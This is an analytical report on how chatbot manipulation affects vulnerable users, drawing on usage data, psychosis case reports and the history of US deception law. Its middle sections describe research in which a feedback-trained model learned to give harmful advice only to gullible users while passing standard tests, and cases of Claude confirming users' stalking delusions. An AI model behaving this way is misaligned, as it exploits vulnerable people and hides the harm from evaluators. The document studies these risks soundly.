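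How vulnerable older people appear also depends on how they are tested. According to *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, researchers who sent people simulated scams without their knowledge consistently found older people more vulnerable, while laboratory tests gave mixed results. In one laboratory test, older participants were better than younger ones at telling real emails from fraudulent ones. Perhaps older people can recognise a scam when asked to look for one, but are less likely to be looking in daily life. If so, a study that announces its purpose would underestimate their risk. In *Age differences in trust and fraud*, Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) reviewed the wider research on age and fraud and found no consensus.

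Experiments on other kinds of influence also don't consistently find that older people are more susceptible. *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence* found that older adults were more easily swayed than young adults by other people's impulsive choices, and that differences in IQ did not explain this. But in *When AI Persuades* (2026), every age group except the youngest trusted misleading AI explanations significantly less than honest ones.

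### Children and teenagers

There is hardly any evidence of this kind for minors. The large chatbot experiments recruited adults, and there seem to be no controlled experiments on how far chatbots can persuade children or teenagers. The closest evidence again comes from research on phishing. In one study covered by the review, Lastdrager and colleagues tested 353 children aged 8 to 13 and found the younger ones more vulnerable. Children are probably easier to influence than adults, but nobody can yet say how much easier, or whether the difference is the same for a homework tutor as for a chatbot that acts as a friend.

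### From policy opinions to money, health and feelings

Akbulut and colleagues found that average effects on one topic did not predict those on another. Each of their experiments covered a single topic, so they could not check whether the people who were swayed on investments would also have been swayed on food supplements. Sabour and colleagues likewise assigned each participant to either financial or emotional scenarios. To learn whether susceptibility is a general trait, researchers would need to test the same people on several topics.

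The finding that different groups react similarly to persuasion is probably only partly general. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive strategy was to supply many factual claims and pieces of evidence, some of them false. The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in effect between versions of the persuader. Most adults can read a list of claims about rail fares and adjust their opinion a little, which may be why different groups react so similarly. Spotting a false claim matters more when the subject is an investment, and people differ a lot in financial knowledge. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises a recent study in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments varied with people's knowledge of the topic and their involvement in it.

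Emotional influence may depend less on claims. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted for seven days with either a person or a model posing as one, as in a romance scam. They trusted the model more and complied with its request 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human partner. This kind of persuader builds a relationship before asking for anything. A lonely person would probably be more vulnerable to it than someone with many friends, even if both would react the same way to an argument about basic income.

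People may also be less on their guard in emotional conversations. When Sabour and colleagues asked for general impressions, 13% and 29% of participants with the two manipulative assistants mentioned signs of a hidden motive in the financial scenarios, compared with only 8% and 10% in the emotional ones. A warning can halve a chatbot's effect on political opinions, so being less suspicious could make people noticeably easier to persuade.

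A participant also loses nothing by changing an opinion on a policy, whereas a decision about money or treatment depends on circumstances that vary widely. A person who can't pay the rent has a reason to want a risky investment to be sound, and a patient in pain has a reason to hope that a supplement works. The political experiments did not test people under that kind of pressure. A varied sample of adults can probably represent most other adults in tests of how far a chatbot shifts policy opinions. A tester would have to show that the same holds for financial, medical or emotional advice before relying on it.

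## Who is seriously affected in real use, and can a model find them?

People who can't pay the rent or are having a breakdown rarely take part in persuasion experiments, but they do use chatbots. AI companies can look for them in their own traffic, and published estimates from OpenAI and Anthropic put signs of severe trouble at less than 1% of use, which is still a great many people. The estimates do not show how much of the trouble the chatbots caused. There is also experimental evidence that a model can learn to behave badly only with the people who reward it for doing so. A test on ordinary users might miss that behaviour completely.

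### Distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three problems in a given week. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, asked outside clinicians to review the guides, and used a detection system to find conversations with those signs. The absolute numbers below are based on 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive gave earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

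| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates. If the old rates still held, the first row would rise to 630,000 and the other two to 1.35 million each.

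These are rough estimates. OpenAI warns that when a problem is this rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 users in every 100,000 show signs of psychosis. A detector that catches 63 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 163 people, about 100 of them false alarms. The apparent rate would be more than twice the true one. The estimates can also be too low, since some people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

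OpenAI's figures are better evidence of how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT than of how many it harms. Even a perfect count of distressed users would not show that ChatGPT had caused their distress. People bring their troubles to it, and among 800 million people some would be suicidal or psychotic in any given week even if chatbots did not exist.

They also don't show how often ChatGPT answered these people badly. OpenAI estimates that an update cut the rate of undesired replies in real traffic by 65% for severe mental health symptoms and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but it does not give the rates themselves. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. That figure probably comes from the model's score of 91% on test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI built such tests around cases its models handled poorly, and says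 the error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

OpenAI has added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for its future models. These tests use people in distress as the reference population. They score the model's replies but don't measure how those replies affect users. The scores also depend on clinicians' views of a good reply, and clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

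### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at what the model was doing. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

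A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". It also rated how vulnerable the user was, for example because they were isolated or in crisis.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In one typical pattern, a user suspected that relatives or government agencies were stalking them, and Claude repeatedly confirmed this, treating technical glitches and other coincidences as proof. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues assume, for illustration, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, for which these rates would mean about 76,000 and 300,000 conversations daily. These rates count conversations, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's, which count people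 per week.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had done something that did not reflect their values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, often to a partner or relative. These rates are probably too low, because people who never realise they were misled do not come back to report it.

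Neither set of figures is precise. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that measure counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a success. The rates for "severe" could therefore be quite inaccurate, and Sharma and colleagues caution against treating any of their rates as definitive.

The rate of moderate or severe potential varied widely by subject. It was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health, and less than 1% in those about software, which made up about 40% of the total. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments did not cover relationships, the subject with the highest rate.

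Users rated as more vulnerable had more conversations with disempowerment potential. This could mean that vulnerable people are easier to mislead, that Claude treats them differently, or that they raise subjects on which any chatbot is likely to respond badly. Often the belief came from the user, who asked Claude to confirm it, and Claude did. One model rated both the user's vulnerability and Claude's behaviour from the same transcript, which could account for some of the correlation.

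### Delusions in medical records

Psychiatrists have begun to look for affected patients in hospital records. In a Danish study, researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, according to PsyPost. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, mainly worsened delusions, Neuroscience News reports. That is about 0.07% of the patients. It matches OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, since OpenAI's figure is a share of all users in a week and the Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over nearly three years. The researchers think they missed many cases. The search could find a case only if a staff member had learned about the chatbot use and written it down.

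In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) carried out a similar review at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and also found a link with worsening symptoms in a small fraction of patients. Dolan (2026) reports in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* that 61% of the Vanderbilt cases were people in their first episode of psychosis.

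Before a first episode of psychosis, a person would usually have no diagnosis to declare. A health screening like the one Sabour and colleagues used would therefore fail to exclude many of these people, and it would be of little use to a researcher who wanted to find them.

Individual cases are similarly hard to predict. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman who developed delusions while using a chatbot intensively. She had no history of psychosis, worked in medicine and understood how AI worked, according to PsyPost. She also had depression, anxiety and ADHD, and took stimulants, so the chatbot was only one possible factor. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with substance-induced mania. A chatbot appeared to support his delusions and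 contradict medical advice.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that this kind of evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, and notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. Someone who is already becoming ill may spend all night talking to a chatbot because of the illness. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's tendency to agree and invent things. This seems plausible and fits the pattern Sharma and colleagues found, but it is still a hypothesis. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, scientists don't yet know how chatbot use and psychosis are linked.

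A tester can object to a chatbot's reply without knowing whether it made the person more ill. For example, telling a frightened person that their imagined stalkers are real is a bad reply either way. Psychiatric News reports research from 2026 in which ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to prompts that suggested psychosis.

### The deaths of minors

The worst alleged harms involve teenagers. Several families sued Character.AI, a chatbot companion service, over the deaths of minors. The company went bankrupt in October 2026 (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). OpenAI faces similar claims, including one from parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself. A California court has combined multiple mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding.

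*AI chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records on an app company's website, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by late October 2026. Moen counts only one substantive ruling, issued in May 2025 in a case against Character.AI. The Character.AI cases ended in settlements, which don't establish whether the chatbot contributed to a death. The lawsuits therefore provide little evidence of how often chatbots harm minors.

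### How a model could learn to single people out

The same behaviour might affect some people more than others, but a chatbot might also behave differently towards different people. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which makes replies like the popular ones more likely. Most users who tell it they have a gambling problem will prefer an honest answer, at least on reflection, but a few will prefer to hear that they are about to win.

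If the chatbot couldn't tell which users want flattery, it would get the best ratings by being honest with everyone. But people reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and some chatbots also keep notes on them. The table uses invented ratings, from 0 to 1, for a population in which 2% want flattery.

| Behaviour | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.792 |
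| Flatters everyone | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.214 |
| Flatters only the 2% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

Selective flattery scores highest, though only by 0.01. The gain is the group's share of users times the improvement in its ratings (2% × 0.50), so it shrinks with the group but never reaches zero. Training can produce this result without anyone intending it, as long as the model picks up some cue that distinguishes the two kinds of user.

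Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this would happen. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In the experiment on targeting, the users talked to a chatbot therapist about problems such as drinking, gambling, theft or violence. Most wanted sound advice, but some were "gameable", meaning they could give a harmful reply a good rating. The chatbot could see notes on each user's character, which described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the therapist.

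Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It scored about the same as before the training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In a version where every user was gameable, adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the model's scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful replies.

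The model could also use a cue unrelated to gullibility. In one variation, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another, there were no notes and both kinds of user began with the same message, so the model could distinguish them only from the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

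Williams and colleagues report these variations for a population in which half the users were gameable, which makes targeting much easier. With the invented ratings above, flattery raises the expected rating only if a user is more than about 55% likely to want it. If half of all users want it, a slight hint is enough to reach that threshold, but if only 2% do, the hint would have to be about 59 times as common among them as among everyone else. A note that a user is gullible might be that informative, but a passing remark probably wouldn't be. The experiments provide evidence that a model can target a rare group using clear cues, or a large group using subtle ones. They provide much less evidence that it can target a rare group using subtle cues, which would be the hardest case to detect.

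"Gameable" also differs from "susceptible" and "vulnerable". If a lonely user follows bad advice, suffers for it and gives it a thumbs-down, the rating trains the model not to give such advice. The users at risk of being targeted are those who like the reply that harms them, at least when they rate it.

### What has changed since 2024

The main weakness of Williams and colleagues' study is that it involved no real users and did not estimate how often such targeting happens in practice. Sharma and colleagues have since provided some evidence that real people reward harmful replies. Among more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users gave lower ratings to conversations in which they had acted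 against their values, presumably because many already regretted it.

But companies do not train models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Many use a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, using it to select from up to 32 replies. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the full set, so the preference model did not much encourage or discourage them. This is more reassuring than the raw ratings, but the test averaged over all the conversations and did not check whether some kinds of user got worse replies.

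Training on the judgements of paid raters should also make targeting harder. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually knows nothing about the rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Companies now also train models on written principles and on artificial data, although human feedback is still important. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage data neither show nor rule out that a deployed model singles out users who are easy to exploit.

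Deployed systems can sort their users, and do so to protect them. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has placed anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a separate version with stronger safeguards (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI also redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models. An experiment on calm adults would test neither protection, so its results could make the product look more dangerous to teenagers or distressed users than it is.

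### What a test on ordinary users would miss

If a model behaves badly only with certain people and none of them took part in a study, the behaviour will be absent from the data. Neither reanalysing the data nor recruiting more participants of the same kind would reveal it. This differs from the problem of an average hiding harm to a small group, where the model treats everyone alike but a few participants react badly. Their reactions are in the data, and a researcher who looks at the right subgroup may find them.

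Tests of a model's conduct have the same weakness. The sycophancy and toxicity tests that Williams and colleagues used contained no gameable users, so nothing in them prompted the model to misbehave. Similarly, a model that exploited only frightened or dependent people might never have exploited Akbulut and colleagues' simulated participants, who all liked to reason things through.

A tester can look for selective behaviour by giving the model the same request twice and changing only what it knows about the user. Williams and colleagues did something close to this to illustrate their result, and it takes little effort. But the tester has to guess which details matter. Age, loneliness and a history of mental illness are natural choices, but hardly anyone would think to try a favourite colour.

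Williams and colleagues suggest checking the model's replies on the kind of conversations it was trained on, which would contain whatever cues it had learned. Only the company that trained the model can do that or search its real conversations, as Anthropic did. An outside evaluator, such as a government institute, would need access to both sets of conversations. Even then, automated checks may not be enough. When the simulated chatbot failed to book a flight and tried to talk the customer out of the trip, the language model meant to catch harmful replies often missed it.

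## Why did courts and regulators move away from the most gullible person?

American courts once came close to judging advertisements by their effect on the most gullible person. From the late 1930s, they allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to ban claims that only the naive would believe. The FTC relaxed this approach slightly in 1963, and in 1983 it adopted the "reasonable consumer" standard. It argued mainly that almost any statement will mislead somebody, and that banning whatever a few people misread also harms the many who read it correctly. Two of the five commissioners dissented, largely because swindlers tend to pick victims who do not act reasonably.

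This law is about deception, so it covers only part of manipulation. But judges and commissioners faced the same choice as someone who tests a chatbot, and they left a long record of their reasons.

### The ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous

The best-known phrase from the older period comes from *Florence Mfg. Co. v. J. C. Dowd & Co* (1910). The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, considered whether shoppers who knew one company's "Keepclean" brushes might buy a rival's "Sta-Kleen" toothbrush by mistake. The judges wrote that the law exists for the public, not for experts, and that the public is a "vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". This description counts credulous people as part of the public without making the reaction of the most credulous member decisive, and even a careful shopper could confuse two such similar names.

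The U.S. Supreme Court gave naive buyers more protection in *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard Education Society* (1937). The case concerned a company that promised a "free" encyclopedia to anyone who paid for an updating service. The Second Circuit had thought the claim too trivial to ban and, as Judge Frank (1953) recalled in *Book-Of-The-Month Club, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, had warned the FTC against "pedantic scrupulosity". The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that citizens have no duty to suspect the people they do business with, and that laws "protect the trusting as well as the suspicious", a passage that Preston and Richards (1986) quote in their history of these cases, *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*. Frank's court was still following the ruling reluctantly in 1953, when it felt "obliged" to uphold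 an FTC order against the Book-of-the-Month Club.

In *Aronberg v. FTC* (1942), the Seventh Circuit applied the toothbrush phrase to advertisements for period-pain remedies that contained dangerous drugs. Two years later, in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Clark (1944) applied it to a cosmetic called "Rejuvenescence Cream". The company argued that no sensible person would expect a cream to restore her youth. Clark replied that the wise might see through the name, but many others were still looking for a fountain of youth. The case is the standard example of protection for the gullible, but Clark also cited an expert who thought the average woman might believe the claim after hearing so much about vitamins and hormones.

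The same court went further in *Gelb v. FTC* (1944), a case about hair dye. The judges doubted that any user was gullible enough to think the dye would colour hair that had not yet grown, but they still let the FTC treat the word "permanent" as a promise that it would.

By then, the FTC considered a claim deceptive if it had a "tendency or capacity" to deceive a substantial number of consumers about something that mattered to their decision. The FTC did not have to prove that anyone had believed the claim, according to Karns's *The Federal Trade Commission's Evolving Deception Policy* (1988), and it never fixed how many consumers counted as a substantial number. Preston and Richards cite a study of 3,337 FTC cases from 1916 to 1973, in which 87.2% showed no sign of tangible evidence except the advertisement itself. The commissioners therefore relied mostly on their own assumptions about how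 credulous the public was.

### Danish pastry

Heinz W. Kirchner sold a swimming aid called Swim-Ezy by mail. It was a flat rubber bladder that the swimmer wore under a bathing suit and inflated through a tube. His advertisements called it invisible and promised that it would make anyone unsinkable and make poor swimmers look like champions.

An FTC hearing examiner found it deceptive to call the Swim-Ezy "invisible", because its inflated bladder made a visible bulge. The commissioners overruled him in an opinion by Commissioner Elman, printed in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1963). Elman accepted that the agency had a duty to protect the gullible, but not to the point of absurdity. Some people will misunderstand even a scrupulously honest claim. Perhaps a few believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker can still sell it under that name. Most Swim-Ezy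 buyers would have understood "invisible" to mean that other swimmers wouldn't notice it.

The commissioners took the other claims more seriously. A bladder around the hips lifts them and pushes the upper body down, so a non-swimmer who trusted the advertisement and stepped into deep water might float with his face underwater. Elman conceded that most readers might not expect to become champion swimmers, but they might still believe that the device made it safe to swim as far out as a champion would. Kirchner asked the Ninth Circuit to review the order, which it upheld in a 1964 opinion by Judge Madden. Lawyers remember the case for its refusal to protect fools, but it also protected poor swimmers from an exaggeration that many people would have discounted, because believing it could have killed them.

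Under Elman's rule, a claim is not deceptive merely because "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience misunderstands it unreasonably. The rule applies only when the mistake is both rare and unreasonable. Elman did not need to decide whether a claim is deceptive when many people misunderstand it unreasonably, and the FTC split over that question twenty years later.

### The reasonable consumer

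James C. Miller III became chairman of the FTC in 1981 and soon asked Congress for a new definition of deception. He complained that the old one was still unclear after 44 years, so businesses did not know what they could say and judges tended to defer to the agency. In testimony that Karns quotes, Miller also argued that the old test hurt consumers. The FTC had banned practices that might mislead "an unreasonable few", even when those practices could benefit most people. If firms risk prosecution whenever somebody misreads an advertisement, providing information becomes more expensive, so they provide less. Consumers then know less about the alternatives, competition weakens and prices rise.

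This argument is good for honest claims that some people misread, as in the pastry example, but much weaker for false claims, because consumers lose nothing useful when those disappear.

Congress did not adopt Miller's definition. Instead, a House committee asked the FTC for a neutral account of existing law. The FTC (1983) answered on 14 October with a letter that became known as the Deception Statement. Under it, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" about something material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. The committee sent the letter back because it was not neutral. Miller and two colleagues applied it anyway in March 1984, in the FTC's decision in *Cliffdale Associates*.

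Cliffdale sold the Ball-Matic, a valve that supposedly cut a car's fuel use by 20% or more. The company's best test showed 11%, and experts for the FTC's staff got about 5% under favourable conditions. All five commissioners found the advertisements deceptive, so the new standard did not change the result, but Michael Pertschuk and Patricia Bailey dissented from the reasoning.

Pertschuk, a former chairman, objected that the majority had withdrawn the law's protection from anyone who does not act reasonably. The FTC had often observed in earlier cases that consumers could "reasonably" read an advertisement in a false way, but he argued that nobody had ever held this to be the only way of proving deception. He worried most about fraud. He said that some sellers live off very trusting people, others are good at wearing down people who are normally cautious, and many victims readily admit afterwards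 that they behaved unreasonably. He asked whether reasonable consumers buy diamonds or land, unseen, from strangers. He also knew of no test for reasonableness, and feared that commissioners would judge how credulous or impulsive the victims had been.

Bailey also pointed out that the word "reasonable" came from accident law, where courts use the "reasonable man" to judge people whose carelessness may injure others. She thought the idea should not be used to judge consumers, who are entitled to take a seller's claims at face value. She listed the people the old test had protected, including the uninformed, children, people with understandable but unreasonable hopes, and average consumers who had let their guard down. The same person may be reasonable on one day and not on another, as the experiments with warnings about chatbots suggest.

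Bailey also expected trials to become slower and more expensive. Once lawyers could argue about what a reasonable consumer would think, the FTC might need surveys and expert witnesses even in simple cases, and the companies it prosecuted would benefit from the delay.

Miller maintained that he had only restated the existing law, and the majority relied heavily on *Kirchner*. Karns doubts that *Kirchner* justifies that reliance, since Elman had also reaffirmed the duty to protect the gullible. The old and new tests give the same result in most cases. A claim is deceptive under both if many people make an understandable mistake, and under neither if only a handful make a foolish one. The results differ when many people make a foolish mistake, which Pertschuk meant his land and diamond examples to illustrate.

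### How large a minority

The 1983 standard is more protective than its name suggests. A reading can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it, and a footnote to the statement adds that a practice is deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. The FTC gave no percentage, but survey figures that Preston and Richards collected from individual cases give some idea of the size of that minority.

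| Case | Share of people surveyed who were open to the false meaning | Outcome on that claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodes Pharmacal, arthritis remedy (1952) | 9% | Enough by itself, according to the FTC |
| Benrus, watch prices (1964) | 14% | Enough |
| Firestone, tyre safety (1972) | 15% | Enough |
| Firestone, another alleged meaning (1972) | 1.4% | Too few |
| Bristol-Myers, antiperspirant residue (1975) | 2–4% | Too few |
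| American Home Products, Anacin for tension (1981) | 17–25% | Counted as evidence of the claim |
| Thompson Medical, pain cream (1984) | 17–38% | Counted as evidence of the claim |

Firestone submitted its survey as a defence because 85% of the people interviewed did not see the alleged claims in its advertising. But the Sixth Circuit found it hard to overturn the FTC's decision if the advertisement had misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public.

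Only the Thompson Medical figures come from a case the FTC decided under the 1983 standard. The earlier surveys counted everyone alike, so they show how large a minority had to be but not whether its members were reasonable. Preston and Richards think that by the 1980s nobody at the FTC wanted a threshold as low as 9% or even 15%. Pertschuk and Bailey's account of the older law puts a substantial number at 20% or 25% in general, and lower where a mistake could cause physical injury or a large financial loss.

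The advertising industry seemed to want a much higher threshold for deception. Its trade association paid for a study in which Jacoby and colleagues showed 2,700 shoppers short television excerpts and asked them true-or-false questions about them. About 30% of the answers were wrong. An advertiser could therefore argue that 30% misunderstanding is normal and that the FTC should object only to the excess, which would make an advertisement that 15% of people misread acceptable. Nobody had yet tried this defence in an FTC case, but Preston and Richards expected that somebody would.

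Their main reply was that misunderstanding differs from deception. People misunderstand an advertisement when they take from it something it does not say or imply, and they are deceived when what they take from it is untrue of the product. When an advertiser lies clearly, every viewer may understand the message perfectly and come away with a false belief. Subtracting the usual rate of misunderstanding would then make no sense.

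The industry was still partly right, because some of the 15% who misread Firestone's advertisement might have misread any tyre advertisement. A 15-percentage-point effect in a chatbot experiment with a control group is therefore better evidence against a model than the 15% was against the advertisement.

A rule about significant minorities does little to protect rare groups. If the chatbot in the invented loan example had misled every vulnerable and highly susceptible user and nobody else, it would still have misled only 5% of users, well below the lowest figure in the table that was enough. If OpenAI's estimates are roughly right, far fewer than 5% of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal intent or psychosis.

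### Targeted groups and intended meanings

A small group gets more protection when a seller targets it. If a seller aims a practice at children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how it would affect an ordinary member of that group. It recognizes, for example, that someone who is dying may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. The FTC cites *Travel King* (1975), in which travel promoters sold seriously ill people trips to the Philippines for "psychic surgery", an operation that did not exist. Nearly everyone in the audience for that offer was seriously ill, although such people are a small share of the public.

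The rule can also reduce protection. The FTC judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Within a vulnerable group, it still considers the ordinary member, so it judges an advertisement for a false cancer cure by how it would affect a typical patient, not the most desperate one.

The statement is less clear about practices that harm a group without being aimed at it. Its summary covers practices that affect a particular group as well as those directed primarily at one, but the fuller discussion mentions only targeting. The difference matters for a general-purpose chatbot, which reaches teenagers and depressed people along with everyone else. The model that Williams and colleagues trained would be an easier case, because it targeted gullible users and gave harmful advice only to them.

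The FTC also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it, so a swindler can't easily defend himself by saying that only a fool would have believed him. This answers much of Pertschuk's objection, as long as the FTC can show what the seller intended. Miller's original proposal to Congress would have gone further by making sellers separately liable, with no mention of reasonableness, for any claim they knew or should have known would be misleading.

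The FTC doesn't expect the reasonable consumer to be especially careful. It accepts that reasonable people may glance only at a headline and skip the fine print, so a true statement further down may not correct a false headline.

### Did the FTC's job become harder?

The Ninth Circuit thought so in *Southwest Sunsites v. FTC* (1986). The case involved sellers who had divided up semi-desert land in West Texas and sold it at 15 to 25 times the price per acre they had paid. They described it as a "good safe investment", although there was almost no resale market. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint in 1982. The commissioners then adopted the Deception Statement, applied it to the case on appeal and unanimously found deception. The sellers protested that the agency had changed the rules after their hearing.

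The court held that all three elements of the new test put a heavier burden on the FTC. The agency now had to show that deception was probable rather than just possible, consider consumers acting reasonably rather than any consumers, and show that the deception was likely to injure people who relied on it. The sellers still lost, because the heavier burden didn't harm them and any evidence that mattered under the old test also mattered under the new one.

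The FTC, however, called the statement "merely a synthesis" of earlier decisions in its brief asking the Supreme Court not to take the case, *Southwest Sunsites, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1986). The agency had an obvious interest in denying a change, since the sellers' complaint depended on one. On the wording alone, the court's reading is more convincing.

It is harder to say how much changed in practice. Pertschuk had asked whether reasonable consumers buy land unseen from strangers. Within about a year, the commissioners had used the new standard to protect people who bought Texas desert from brokers by telephone. The idea of a reasonable consumer was evidently quite flexible. But the cases the FTC won don't show how many it decided not to bring. The standard is still in force, and the FTC has since applied it to companies that sell AI products.

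### Obscenity and the average reader

Obscenity law went through a similar change earlier. In *R v Hicklin* (1868), an English case about an anti-Catholic pamphlet, Chief Justice Cockburn asked whether a publication tended to corrupt people "whose minds are open to such immoral influences" and who might get hold of it. Many American courts adopted this test. Under it, courts could rule a serious book obscene because of a few passages that might excite an impressionable schoolboy.

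The US Supreme Court rejected this approach in two 1957 decisions. Michigan had made it a crime to sell the general public any book that might corrupt the young, and Alfred Butler had sold one to an adult police officer. In *Butler v. Michigan*, Justice Frankfurter wrote that the law would limit adults to reading what was fit for children, which was "to burn the house to roast the pig". A few months later, in *Roth v. United States*, the Court replaced the most susceptible reader with the average person, who applies community standards to the work as a whole. It held that the *Hicklin* test could cover serious writing about sex and so restricted free speech too much.

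Miller's argument about advertising was similar, because in both cases a rule designed for a few people took something away from everybody else. The strength of that objection depends on what everybody else loses. Adults in Michigan lost access to novels, but stopping a dishonest lender from lying would deprive its customers only of the lies.

The Court still took susceptible people into account. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), it allowed states to ban the sale to minors of material that adults were free to buy, much like the FTC's treatment of advertising aimed at children. In *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), it held that jurors could count unusually sensitive adults as part of the community but could not use them as the standard. Similarly, an average effect in an experiment includes sensitive participants but is not based on them alone.

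### The least sophisticated debtor

US debt-collection law kept the older approach, at least in name. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 bans false and misleading ways of collecting consumer debts, and most federal appeals courts ask how a collector's letter would strike the "least sophisticated consumer". The FTC had already changed its own standard when the Eleventh Circuit decided *Jeter v. Credit Bureau* (1985), an influential early case, but the court reasoned from the older FTC cases, which were the law when Congress passed the act.

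There is also a practical case for treating debtors differently from shoppers. Debtors cannot choose another collector, and a collection letter may frighten them, whereas shoppers can ignore an advertisement they distrust. Collectors can also state plainly what a person owes without losing much useful speech.

Courts have not taken the phrase "least sophisticated consumer" literally. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), the Second Circuit found mass-produced collection letters misleading because they carried the signature of a lawyer who had never considered the debtor's case. The court said the standard protects the gullible as well as the shrewd, but it assumed that even the least sophisticated consumer has some basic knowledge of the world and reads a collection notice with some care. It refused to hold collectors liable for "bizarre or idiosyncratic" readings. In *Gammon v. GC Services* (1994),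 the Seventh Circuit adopted the term "unsophisticated consumer" instead, because the least sophisticated consumer would literally be the person on the very last rung of the ladder.

Under either name, the hypothetical debtor is naive but competent. The standard probably wouldn't cover someone having a psychotic episode, who might read a threat into any letter.

### Australia and Canada

Australian courts consider how a class of people would react. In *Campomar v Nike International* (2000), the High Court had to decide whether a Spanish company's sale of a "Nike Sport Fragrance" in Australian pharmacies would mislead shoppers. It considered ordinary or reasonable members of the class of likely buyers, and held that a court may disregard reactions that are "extreme or fanciful". It concluded that ordinary or reasonable buyers would probably connect the perfume with the sportswear company.

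The High Court used this imagined buyer to judge claims made to the public at large. When a seller deals with an identified person, Australian courts consider that person and what the seller knew about them. Chatbots share features of both cases. A company offers the same product to millions of people, but each conversation is with one user, about whom the model may have a lot of information.

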